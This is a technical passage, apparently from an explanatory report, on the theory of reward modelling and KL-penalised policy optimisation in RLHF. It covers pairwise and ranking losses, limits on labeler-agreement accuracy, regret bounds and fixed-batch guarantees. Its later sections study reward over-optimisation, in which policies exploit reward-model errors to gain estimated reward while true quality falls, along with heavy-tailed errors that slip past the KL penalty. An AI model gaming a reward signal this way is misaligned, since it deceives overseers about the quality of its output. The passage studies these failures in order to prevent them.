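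If 80 of 100 labelers prefer one response to another, the loss on that pair is smallest when their rewards differ by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. With a single labeler, no gap is best, because widening it always lowers the loss. Most of the 2022 comparisons had only one labeler, so a model that could score every response separately would have pushed the gaps towards infinity. A network instead uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its scores are a compromise between choices that would change those parameters in different ways.

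The compromise is easiest to analyse when the reward is linear, as Pacchiano and colleagues assumed: r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) lists d features of the response and θ holds their unknown weights. The reward gap is then θ · ( φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) ), so estimating θ is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the feature differences as inputs. For example, suppose the features are length in hundreds of words, with weight 0.5, and the number of invented facts, with weight −1.5. A response that is 100 words longer than the other and has one fewer invented fact scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points higher and should win 88 per cent of comparisons. The loss is convex in θ, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

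A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, computes its own features. They are the entries of the vector it produces at the end of the text, just before its output layer. Liu and colleagues report that this vector has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a single set of weights that turns the vector into one score.

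### What comparisons leave undetermined

The loss contains only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. In the linear case, a feature that describes only the prompt, such as its length, has a difference of zero in every comparison, so its weight cannot be estimated from the data.

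These offsets don't change which policy is best, with or without a KL penalty, because a policy chooses responses, not prompts. But we still need a convention to fix them. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, which left the offsets between prompts as the network had learned them. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the scores of all possible responses to each prompt to sum to zero. This is convenient in a proof, but the sum is impossible to compute for text.

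Differences within a prompt can be undetermined too. Suppose labelers compare response A only with B, and C only with D. If the four scores can vary independently, raising the scores of A and B by the same amount fits the data equally well, so the comparisons don't determine whether A is better than C. A ranking links all the responses in it. Responses outside the ranking can be linked to it only through features they share with responses that labelers compared.

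### Rankings of more than two responses

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeler picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. If r₍ₖ₎ is the reward of the response in place k, the probability of the ranking is the product, over k = 1 to K, of

exp(r₍ₖ₎) / ( exp(r₍ₖ₎) + exp(r₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + exp(r₍K₎) )

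For three responses with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the best comes first with probability 0.665, and the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.731. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.486.

Ouyang and colleagues instead split each ranking into pairs and used the pairwise loss. In the example, this changes the ranking's probability from 0.486 to 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. The values differ because the product treats the three pairs as independent and therefore assigns 12.7 per cent of the total probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain.

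Splitting rankings into pairs also made the reward model overfit within a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because each response could take part in K − 1 separate updates. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also let the network process each response only once. They averaged the loss over the pairs in a ranking, so a ranking of nine responses counts as much as a ranking of four, although it can hold about four times as much information.

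Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that if people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model, both methods recover a linear reward as the number of rankings grows. Splitting rankings into pairs works because each pair then follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With many rankings, the full likelihood gives the more precise estimate. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, it also had a smaller error than splitting, and the difference was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4. Their error bound for a finite number of rankings is worse for the full likelihood, with an extra factor of K², but they think this comes from a loose proof.

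The gain in precision depends on people ranking by successive choices, picking the best response, then the next best. If they don't, but each pair still follows the Bradley–Terry model, splitting the ranking into pairs still recovers the reward, while the full likelihood may not. The 2022 labelers used a different process, rating responses from 1 to 7 before ranking them, so splitting may have been safer as well as simpler.

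Rankings help because they give the order of the options, not because people are shown more of them. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study a learner that repeatedly shows a set of k options to find one that is nearly the best. If the learner is told only the winner of each set, it needs as many rounds in the worst case as it would with pairs, however large k is. If it is told the top m in order, their lower bound on the number of rounds falls by a factor of m.

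### How accurate a reward model could be

Even the true reward function can't predict every label, because labelers disagree. The two patterns of disagreement described earlier, with all comparisons equally hard or with each one either unanimous or evenly split, mark the limits of the best possible accuracy. For a given comparison, let q be the probability that a randomly chosen labeler picks the more popular response, and let a = 2q − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Two independent labelers agree with probability

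q² + (1 − q)² = (1 + a²)/2

The best predictor always names the more popular response and is right with probability q = (1 + a)/2. The training labelers in 2022 agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, so a² averages 2 × 0.726 − 1 = 0.452 over all comparisons. The best possible accuracy depends on the average of a, which this figure doesn't fix but does confine:

- Since a lies between 0 and 1, a² is never larger than a. The average of a is therefore at least 0.452, and the best accuracy is at least (1 + 0.452)/2 = 72.6 per cent. This is the exact value if a is always 0 or 1.
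- The average of a can't exceed the square root of the average of a², which is 0.672. The best accuracy is therefore at most (1 + 0.672)/2 = 83.6 per cent, which requires a to be the same for every comparison.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. If 95 per cent of labelers prefer the same response on slightly over half of the comparisons, and 60 per cent do on the others, labelers also agree 72.6 per cent of the time, and the best possible accuracy is 78.7 per cent.

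The reward models were 72.4 per cent accurate for labelers in their training data, which was therefore between 0.2 and 11.2 points below the best possible accuracy. They were 69.6 per cent accurate for other labelers, which was 3 to 14 points below the best possible if those labelers agreed with one another as often as the first group did.

The calculation assumes that the two labelers choose independently, that agreement and accuracy were measured on similar comparisons, and that the predictor has no information about which labeler is choosing. A model with data on each labeler's preferences could be more accurate. The agreement rate's margin of error of 1.5 points widens the range to between 71.1 and 84.7 per cent.

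A third label per comparison would not narrow it, because the rate at which three labelers are unanimous, (1 + 3a²)/4, again depends only on the average of a². A fourth label would help, because four labelers would be unanimous 49.0 per cent of the time if all comparisons were equally hard, but 52.1 per cent if every comparison were either unanimous or evenly split.

Accuracy also measures only whether the reward model ranks two responses in the right order. A model could have perfect accuracy even if the differences between its scores were badly wrong, and reinforcement learning uses those differences.

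### Small average errors and large individual ones

Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the estimated weights θ̂ for a linear reward with known, fixed features. Let u_i be the difference in features in comparison i. The error in the estimated reward gap for that comparison is (θ̂ − θ) · u_i. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root mean square of these errors over the n comparisons is at most

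C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

where C is a constant and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all possible reward gaps. (When the features don't vary in every direction, the full statement adds a small correction.) Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and four times as many features double it.

The bound limits the average error on pairs like those in the data. This doesn't guarantee a good policy, because a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward tends to pick responses that the model overrates. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Labelers compare A with B 1,000 times and C with B once. C wins its only comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood gives C an unlimited score, or the highest score allowed, and the policy always answers with C, which is 2 points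 worse than A. The expected loss is therefore 0.27 × 2 = 0.54, even if labelers compare A with B a million times.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) attributes overfitting in reward models to this behaviour of the loss on rarely compared responses. It proposes moving the recorded labels towards the model's predictions as training proceeds. When a pair has many comparisons, they still determine its scores, while a single surprising result gradually loses its influence.

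Zhu and colleagues instead judge each response by its lowest plausible reward, a remedy called pessimism. In the example, A has won about 731 of 1,000 comparisons with B, so its reward is unlikely to be less than 0.88 above B's. C has won its only comparison, which would have a 5 per cent chance of happening even if C's reward were 2.94 below B's. A pessimist therefore values C at −2.94 and chooses A.

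Pessimism can miss the best response. If C were the best, a pessimistic method would still choose A, because one comparison is too little evidence. A performance guarantee therefore needs an assumption about coverage, which is how much probability the policy that produced the data gives to the responses a good policy would produce. If a supervised model gives a response a probability of one in a thousand, the response appears in fewer than 1 per cent of rankings of nine. Prompts in the 2022 data usually had a single ranking, so labelers would almost certainly never have seen that response.

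With a linear reward, coverage can come from other responses that share the same features. Zhu and colleagues show this with four possible responses and weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Labelers compare responses 1 and 2 in n − 1 comparisons and responses 2 and 3 in one. They never see response 4, which is the best. But responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, and so do responses 4 and 3, so the many comparisons show accurately how much better response 4 is than response 3. The weight of the first feature depends on the single comparison between responses 2 and 3. If response 2 wins, maximum likelihood makes that weight positive, and the policy that maximizes the estimated reward picks response 1 or 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that this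 policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In their simulations, with n up to 500, the average error of the estimate shrank as the bound predicts, but the policy that maximized the estimated reward did not improve.

In general, let φ_π be the average features of the responses that policy π gives, v the features of some reference response, and Σ the average of u_i u_iᵀ over the data, which records how much the comparisons vary in each direction. The pessimistic value of π is

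θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f √( (φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v) )

where f is the error bound above. The square root is large when π's responses differ from the reference in ways that the comparisons seldom tested. Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest pessimistic value loses at most a constant times f multiplied by this square root for the best policy. The data need to cover only what the best policy does, not every possible response. They also prove that when this square root is at most Λ, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order Λ√(d/n).

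Finding the lowest plausible reward is practical for a linear model but not for a large network. Zhu and colleagues regard the 2022 procedure's KL penalty as a substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The substitute is rough because the penalty depends on how probable a response is under the supervised model, not on how many informative comparisons bear on its score. These are correlated only because supervised models generated most of the responses that labelers compared.

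### Dependence on the reward range

The factor 1/γ in the error bound grows exponentially with the reward range, as in the query bound of Wang and colleagues, because comparisons that one response almost always wins give little information about the size of the reward gap. Liu and colleagues express this through the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. One comparison of two responses with a reward gap of z has Fisher information σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the standard error after m comparisons is 1/√(mσ(z)(1 − σ(z))).

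| Reward gap | How often the worse response wins | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 2 | 12% | 950 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 2,200,000 |

The problem was probably mild for the pairs that Ouyang and colleagues collected. If all comparisons were equally hard, the majority of 83.6 per cent derived above would correspond to a reward gap of 1.6. Estimating that gap with the same precision would take about 730 comparisons.

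The number of comparisons needed can in fact grow exponentially when a learner compares its responses with a weak opponent's. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 9 and 10 and the opponent's has 0. The good responses lose to it about 12 and 5 times in 100,000, respectively, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell which is better. If the two are compared with each other instead, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time.

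Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this observation in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* to design an algorithm for which the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range R. Training runs in about R stages. In each stage, the policy competes against a fixed opponent, initially the supervised model. A bonus in the objective encourages exploration by favouring policies that might plausibly beat the opponent often. The trained policy then becomes the opponent for the next stage. While the opponent is much worse than the best policy, each stage improves on it by at least a constant amount of reward. Once the opponent is nearly as good as the best policy, the remaining comparisons are close enough to be informative.

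The algorithm needs on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best policy. Earlier researchers had conjectured that exponential growth in R might be unavoidable, and this result shows that it is not. But for R = 10, R⁷ is ten million while e^10 is only 22,000, and ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller only once R exceeds about 21. When the rewards of two responses differ by that much, the worse one wins about once in a billion comparisons. The proof also requires people to judge new responses throughout training, which Ouyang and colleagues had them do only to a limited extent.

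The advice to choose a strong opponent has some experimental support at ordinary reward ranges. Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in several rounds of direct preference optimisation, using another reward model instead of human judges. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward rose from −3.35 after the second round to −0.02 after the third. When one came from the initial model, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The paper's table swaps the two third-round figures, which contradicts its text and main results.) Win rates against the initial model were close, at 91 and 89 per cent, because a win rate against a weak opponent changes little with further improvement.

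### From linear rewards to a fine-tuned transformer

In a real reward model, training changes the features as well as the final weights. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to rewards that are not linear in their parameters, but the extended bound contains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and doesn't shrink with more data. They do show that the true reward still minimises the expected loss, even when rankings are split into pairs, but the bound doesn't establish that a network trained on more and more comparisons approaches the true reward.

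Luo and colleagues prove a bound that does shrink for deep networks. They assume that the reward is a smooth function of d inputs, with a smoothness s that roughly counts how many derivatives it has. They also describe how clear people's preferences are by a number α between 0 and 1, which is higher when the best response seldom has a close rival. The loss of the policy that picks the highest-scoring response then falls with the number of comparisons N as

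N^( −s / ((d + 2s)(3 − 2α)) )

With ten inputs and s = 2, halving the loss takes about two million times as many comparisons when α is near 0, and 128 times as many when α is near 1. Clear preferences help, even though large reward gaps are hard to measure, because the policy only has to pick the best response, not measure how much better it is than the next. With 4,096 inputs, the exponent is below 0.0005 even for the clearest preferences, so no realistic amount of data would reduce the loss much. The bound also grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text.

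In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) obtain a convergence rate that doesn't worsen with the number of features. They return to linear rewards and study how well a policy trained on n prompts with a KL penalty performs on new prompts. Their main assumption is that the features seen in training nearly span those of every possible prompt and response, with a leftover part that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The performance gap between the trained policy and the best one then shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Intuitively, directions that never occur in the features can't cause errors, however many there are. The constant in the bound depends on how unevenly the features vary across directions, so a high dimension can still loosen the bound indirectly.

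This result concerns a different source of error from the others. Li and colleagues assume that the true rewards are available during training, so n is the number of prompts, not human comparisons, and the bound leaves out any error in the reward model. They also assume that the responses to a prompt have linearly independent features, so a prompt can't have more possible responses than there are features. Reaching the rate takes n² steps of gradient ascent on all prompts at once, or n⁴ updates on one random prompt at a time. For the 31,144 prompts of 2022, n² is nearly a billion, while the 2022 run made about 4,000 updates. Li and colleagues tested their rates only in simulations with 24 and 32 features.

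The linear theory would not explain the 2022 reward model's accuracy even if the model's features had been fixed. A model of that size has around 4,096 features, and the data contained 33,207 rankings. With its unknown constant set to 1 and γ at its largest possible value of 1/4, Zhu and colleagues' bound for split rankings allows a typical error of 4 × √(4,096/33,207) ≈ 1.4 in a reward gap. An error that large could make the model predict an 80 per cent majority for one of two responses that people choose equally often. In fact, Ouyang and colleagues trained all 6 billion parameters, at least 5,000 for every pair of responses in the data, and the model still predicted about 70 per cent of choices by new labelers.

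That figure is measured directly and does not depend on these assumptions about the form of the reward. But the test responses came from the same models as the training responses, so the figure may not hold for responses that a policy later learns to write.

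## Optimising the policy against the estimated reward

Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has an exact formula.

### The exact solution of the penalised problem

Let π_ref be the reference policy and r the estimated reward. Leaving out the prompt and the pretraining term, the objective is

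J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

and the policy that maximises it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β, and dividing by Z makes the results sum to one. To check that this policy is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z, and substitute this into J:

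J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence is zero when π = π* and positive for any other policy, so π* is the only maximiser.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

| Response | Estimated reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 41% | 10% |
| B | 1 | 29% | 47% | 31% |
| C | 3 | 1% | 12% | 59% |

With β = 1, the formula multiplies C's probability by e³ ≈ 20 and then divides by Z ≈ 1.69. The average estimated reward rises from 0.32 to 0.82, with a divergence of 0.30 nats. Halving β raises the average to 2.07 and the divergence to 2.21 nats.

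If the rewards span a range R, no probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(R/β), because exp(r/β) and Z both lie between the same two bounds. In the example, the maximum factor is 20 for β = 1 and 403 for β = 0.5. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, so in practice the reference policy can exclude a response only by making it extremely improbable.

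The limit is very loose at the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used. Even if rewards span a range of only 1, it is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. The formula also assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities and has been trained to the optimum. PPO moves a network towards that optimum in small steps, and there is no guarantee that InstructGPT's roughly 4,000 updates brought it close.

### How the penalty speeds up learning

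In ordinary bandit problems, the worst-case regret after T rounds grows as √T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits Zhao and colleagues' 2024 and 2025 papers with showing that regret grows only as log T when the objective includes the KL penalty. After 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log T is 9.2.

The improvement comes from the shape of the objective. A policy π scores β KL(π ‖ π*) lower on J than the best policy π*, and this loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the estimated reward. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their true rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. The best policy gives the better response 73.1 per cent of the time. A learner that estimates the difference as 1.2 gives it 76.9 per cent of the time and loses 0.0037. A learner that estimates it as 1.1 loses 0.00095, so halving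 the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

After t comparisons, the error is typically proportional to 1/√t, so with a penalty the loss is proportional to 1/t. Because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows as log T, so does the total loss. Without a penalty, the learner always gives whichever response looks better, and a mistake loses the whole difference in reward. In the hardest problems this difference is about as large as the error, so the losses are proportional to 1/√t and add up to order √T.

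The penalty also provides some exploration. The exact solution gives every response at least e^(−R/β) times its reference probability, so the learner keeps trying everything the reference policy would try. Earlier algorithms still raised the estimated reward of uncertain responses, or lowered it when learning from a fixed batch. Wu and colleagues prove that neither adjustment is necessary. In each round, their learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a judge compares them. The learner then refits the reward to all the comparisons so far and puts the estimate into the exact solution. They call this greedy sampling because the learner uses its estimate without adjusting for uncertainty, although the policy still randomises.

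For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order e^(1/β) d log(NT), where d is the eluder dimension, N is the number of candidate reward functions and T is the number of rounds. The factor e^(1/β) is 2.7 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 0.2. With β = 0.2 and the other constants left out, e^(1/β) log T falls below √T only after about five million rounds. In simulations with six responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with an exploration bonus, but its regret grew at a similar rate. Wu and colleagues also prove a logarithmic bound for preferences with no underlying reward, where the goal is a penalised version of the von Neumann winner.

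The eluder dimension can be very large for rich classes of functions. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes it from the bound. With a penalty, the probabilities that any two policies the learner might use give to a response differ by at most a factor that depends on β, so data from past rounds are always informative about the current policy. For a learner that sees noisy rewards, the regret is of order (e^(2/β)/β) log T log(NT), and the paper extends the result to comparisons. Removing the eluder dimension makes the exponential factor larger. Greedy sampling has a better guarantee than an exploration bonus only when the penalty is strong.

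Fast learning is also possible with penalties other than the KL divergence. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that regret grows as (log T)² for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Their preference model allows cycles. Their bound grows only as 1/β, with no exponential factor, but it also grows as the fourth power of the number of features and holds only if the features of the available responses are sufficiently varied.

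### Learning only which response is best

These regrets measure how fast a learner finds the whole penalised policy, with the right probability for every response. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only the response with the highest fitted reward and measures how much worse it is than the truly best one. Under greedy learning, the expected total of these losses stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of rounds.

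The result requires that, under every candidate reward function, the best response to a prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Small errors in the estimate then don't change which response ranks first. The probability of an error large enough to do so falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. If that probability starts at 1 and falls by one per cent per round, for example, the expected total number of rounds in which the learner is wrong is 100.

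A margin is a strong assumption for text, where moving a comma can produce another response that is almost as good. Kang defends it as restricting the result to differences users can reliably notice. The constant also doesn't limit what users lose during learning, because they still receive randomised responses. A developer who wanted to use the top-ranked response would also have to find it among all possible texts.

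| Result | What counts as a loss | Growth of regret over T rounds | Comparisons needed from one fixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Shortfall in the penalised objective | log T | Order 1/ε |
| Wang, Hong and Wang | Shortfall in the penalised objective | (log T)² | Not covered |
| Lee and colleagues | Shortfall in the penalised objective | (log T)² | Not covered |
| Kang | Shortfall in the reward of the top-ranked response | Constant | Order log(1/ε) |

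All four results assume that the true reward or preference function is among the candidates, that the learner fits it and computes the resulting policy exactly, and that the reference policy stays fixed. Only the last assumption clearly holds for the 2022 procedure.

The results for a fixed batch come closest to what Ouyang and colleagues did. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues need at most

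6 e^(2/β + 1) C log(N/δ) / (βε)

comparisons to come within ε of the best penalised value with probability 1 − δ, where C measures how well the batch covers the reference policy's responses. With β = 1, C = 1, a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is about 200,000 comparisons. With β = 0.02, it is more than 10^49. Wu and colleagues also define C from the frequencies of responses in the batch, which makes it infinite for text, since almost every possible response is missing. If C instead reflects the process that generated the batch, it could be close to 1 for the 2022 data, because supervised models wrote most of the responses.

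### Over-optimisation

The estimate in these proofs converges on the true reward, but a reward model fitted to one batch keeps its errors. In the example with three responses, suppose that C is a confident invention whose true reward is −1, although the reward model gives it 3:

| Policy | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| β = 1 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
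| β = 0.5 | 2.07 | −0.28 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward first rises as the policy moves from A to B, then falls as the policy moves to C. The estimated reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern on InstructGPT's prompts. Using human judges would have required too many judgments, so they treated the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90 per cent of them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

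They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, but it makes high-scoring responses more likely, and its divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed these formulas:

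- Best-of-n: d (a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes the initial gain and b how quickly errors outweigh it. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The formula for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

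Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons for one pass improved results, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

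Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty only limited how far the policy moved, much as ending training early would have. This is consistent with the labelers' poor ratings of the 2022 models with β = 0, since without a penalty a training run of fixed length may go past the peak in gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to training settings.

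Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If the estimated reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, choosing responses with a higher estimated reward raises the true reward by half as much on average. This kind of noise makes optimisation less effective but never makes the policy worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

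Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should therefore help. If developers split a total distance d into k equal stages and retrain before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of b d log k. This assumes that a and b stay constant across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Their experiments also leave out the difference between what labelers choose and what people want, because the gold model was correct by definition.

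### Newer measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data don't favour either formula.

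Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows as

√( min( log M, K ) )

Their theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. A divergence of K nats allows roughly the same gain as picking the best of e^K draws, which grows as √K. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. Beyond a divergence of about log M, the policy therefore has nothing more to gain and risks exploiting errors in the estimated reward. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more divergence.

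Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for each M, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, too close to the √(log M) result to distinguish the two. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better for the two larger models by a statistically significant margin.

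The curve kept its shape when the exact solution, computed by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt by exp(r/β), replaced best-of-n. It also held approximately when random noise reversed a third of the labels. These experiments involved no policy training or human judgments, so they did not test whether PPO with human comparisons follows the same curve.

### When the KL penalty fails

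The size of the reward model's rare, extreme errors determines whether a KL penalty can keep the policy from exploiting them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the estimated reward as true quality plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high estimated reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet are no better than it in true quality.

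Such a policy behaves normally except that it occasionally gives a response with an enormous error. Suppose it makes errors above 1,000 happen once in 100 responses. This raises the average estimated reward by about 10 or more. Making errors above a million happen once in 100,000 responses has the same effect. The KL divergence depends on how rare those errors were under the reference policy:

| Error above | New probability | Divergence if the original probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
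|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the estimated reward has a heavy upper tail, the policy can make the penalty arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and larger errors, whereas with a light tail the penalty stays near 10 nats. The exact solution also fails with a heavy tail, because the sum Z is infinite for every β and no policy is best. A bounded reward prevents this, but clipping scores can create new errors if large differences in reward are real.

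Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately normal, which is light-tailed. It was less clear whether its scores for random token sequences were light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a divergence of 13 nats.

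Light-tailed, independent errors would not produce the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors instead depend on quality, so the features that inflate a score also make the response worse, like the confident invention in the example. A KL penalty gives no general protection against such errors. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

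### A penalty that tracks the reward model's error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance for this purpose. They propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which up to constants is

C(π) = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

This is how many times more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does, averaged over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a millionfold increase counts only twice as much as a thousandfold one.

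C(π) limits how much the reward model's error can grow. If its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is e, its average error on π's responses is at most e√C(π). For the heavy-tailed policies in the table above, C(π) is about 100,000 in the first row and 100 million in the second. The second policy has a smaller KL penalty than the first, but its chi-squared penalty is a thousand times larger.

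Huang and colleagues show that using both penalties together limits the increase in any response's probability to a factor of about 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) for the KL penalty alone. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the best policy under both penalties produces A 46 per cent of the time, B 49 per cent and C 5 per cent. If C is the invention, the average true reward is 0.45, compared with −0.28 under the KL penalty alone. If C is worth 3, the average is only 0.63, compared with 2.07. The combined penalty protects against errors but gives up most of the gain from a good response that the reference policy rarely writes.

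Their algorithm, χPO, applies the combined penalty by changing one line of direct preference optimisation. From a fixed batch of n comparisons between the reference policy's responses, it comes within order

R e^(2R) √( C(π′) log N / n )

of the true reward of any chosen policy π′, where N is the number of candidate policies. The batch has to cover only π′, as with the pessimistic methods for linear rewards.

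This is compatible with the logarithmic regret results, in which the KL penalty is sufficient, because the two use different measures of success. Wu and colleagues fix β and compare the learner with the best penalised policy, while Huang and colleagues compare true rewards. The best penalised policy can fall short of another policy's reward by up to β times that policy's KL divergence. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 against a policy whose KL divergence is 5 nats, β must be at most 0.02, which makes the factor e^(2/β) in the fixed-batch bound at least e^100.

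χPO's guarantee has conditions of its own. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a class of policies that contains the best penalised one, and it still grows exponentially with the reward range. The best β depends on C(π′), which developers don't know in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that when preferences have no underlying reward, no algorithm can succeed with a batch that covers only the target policy.

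## What is optimised when people disagree

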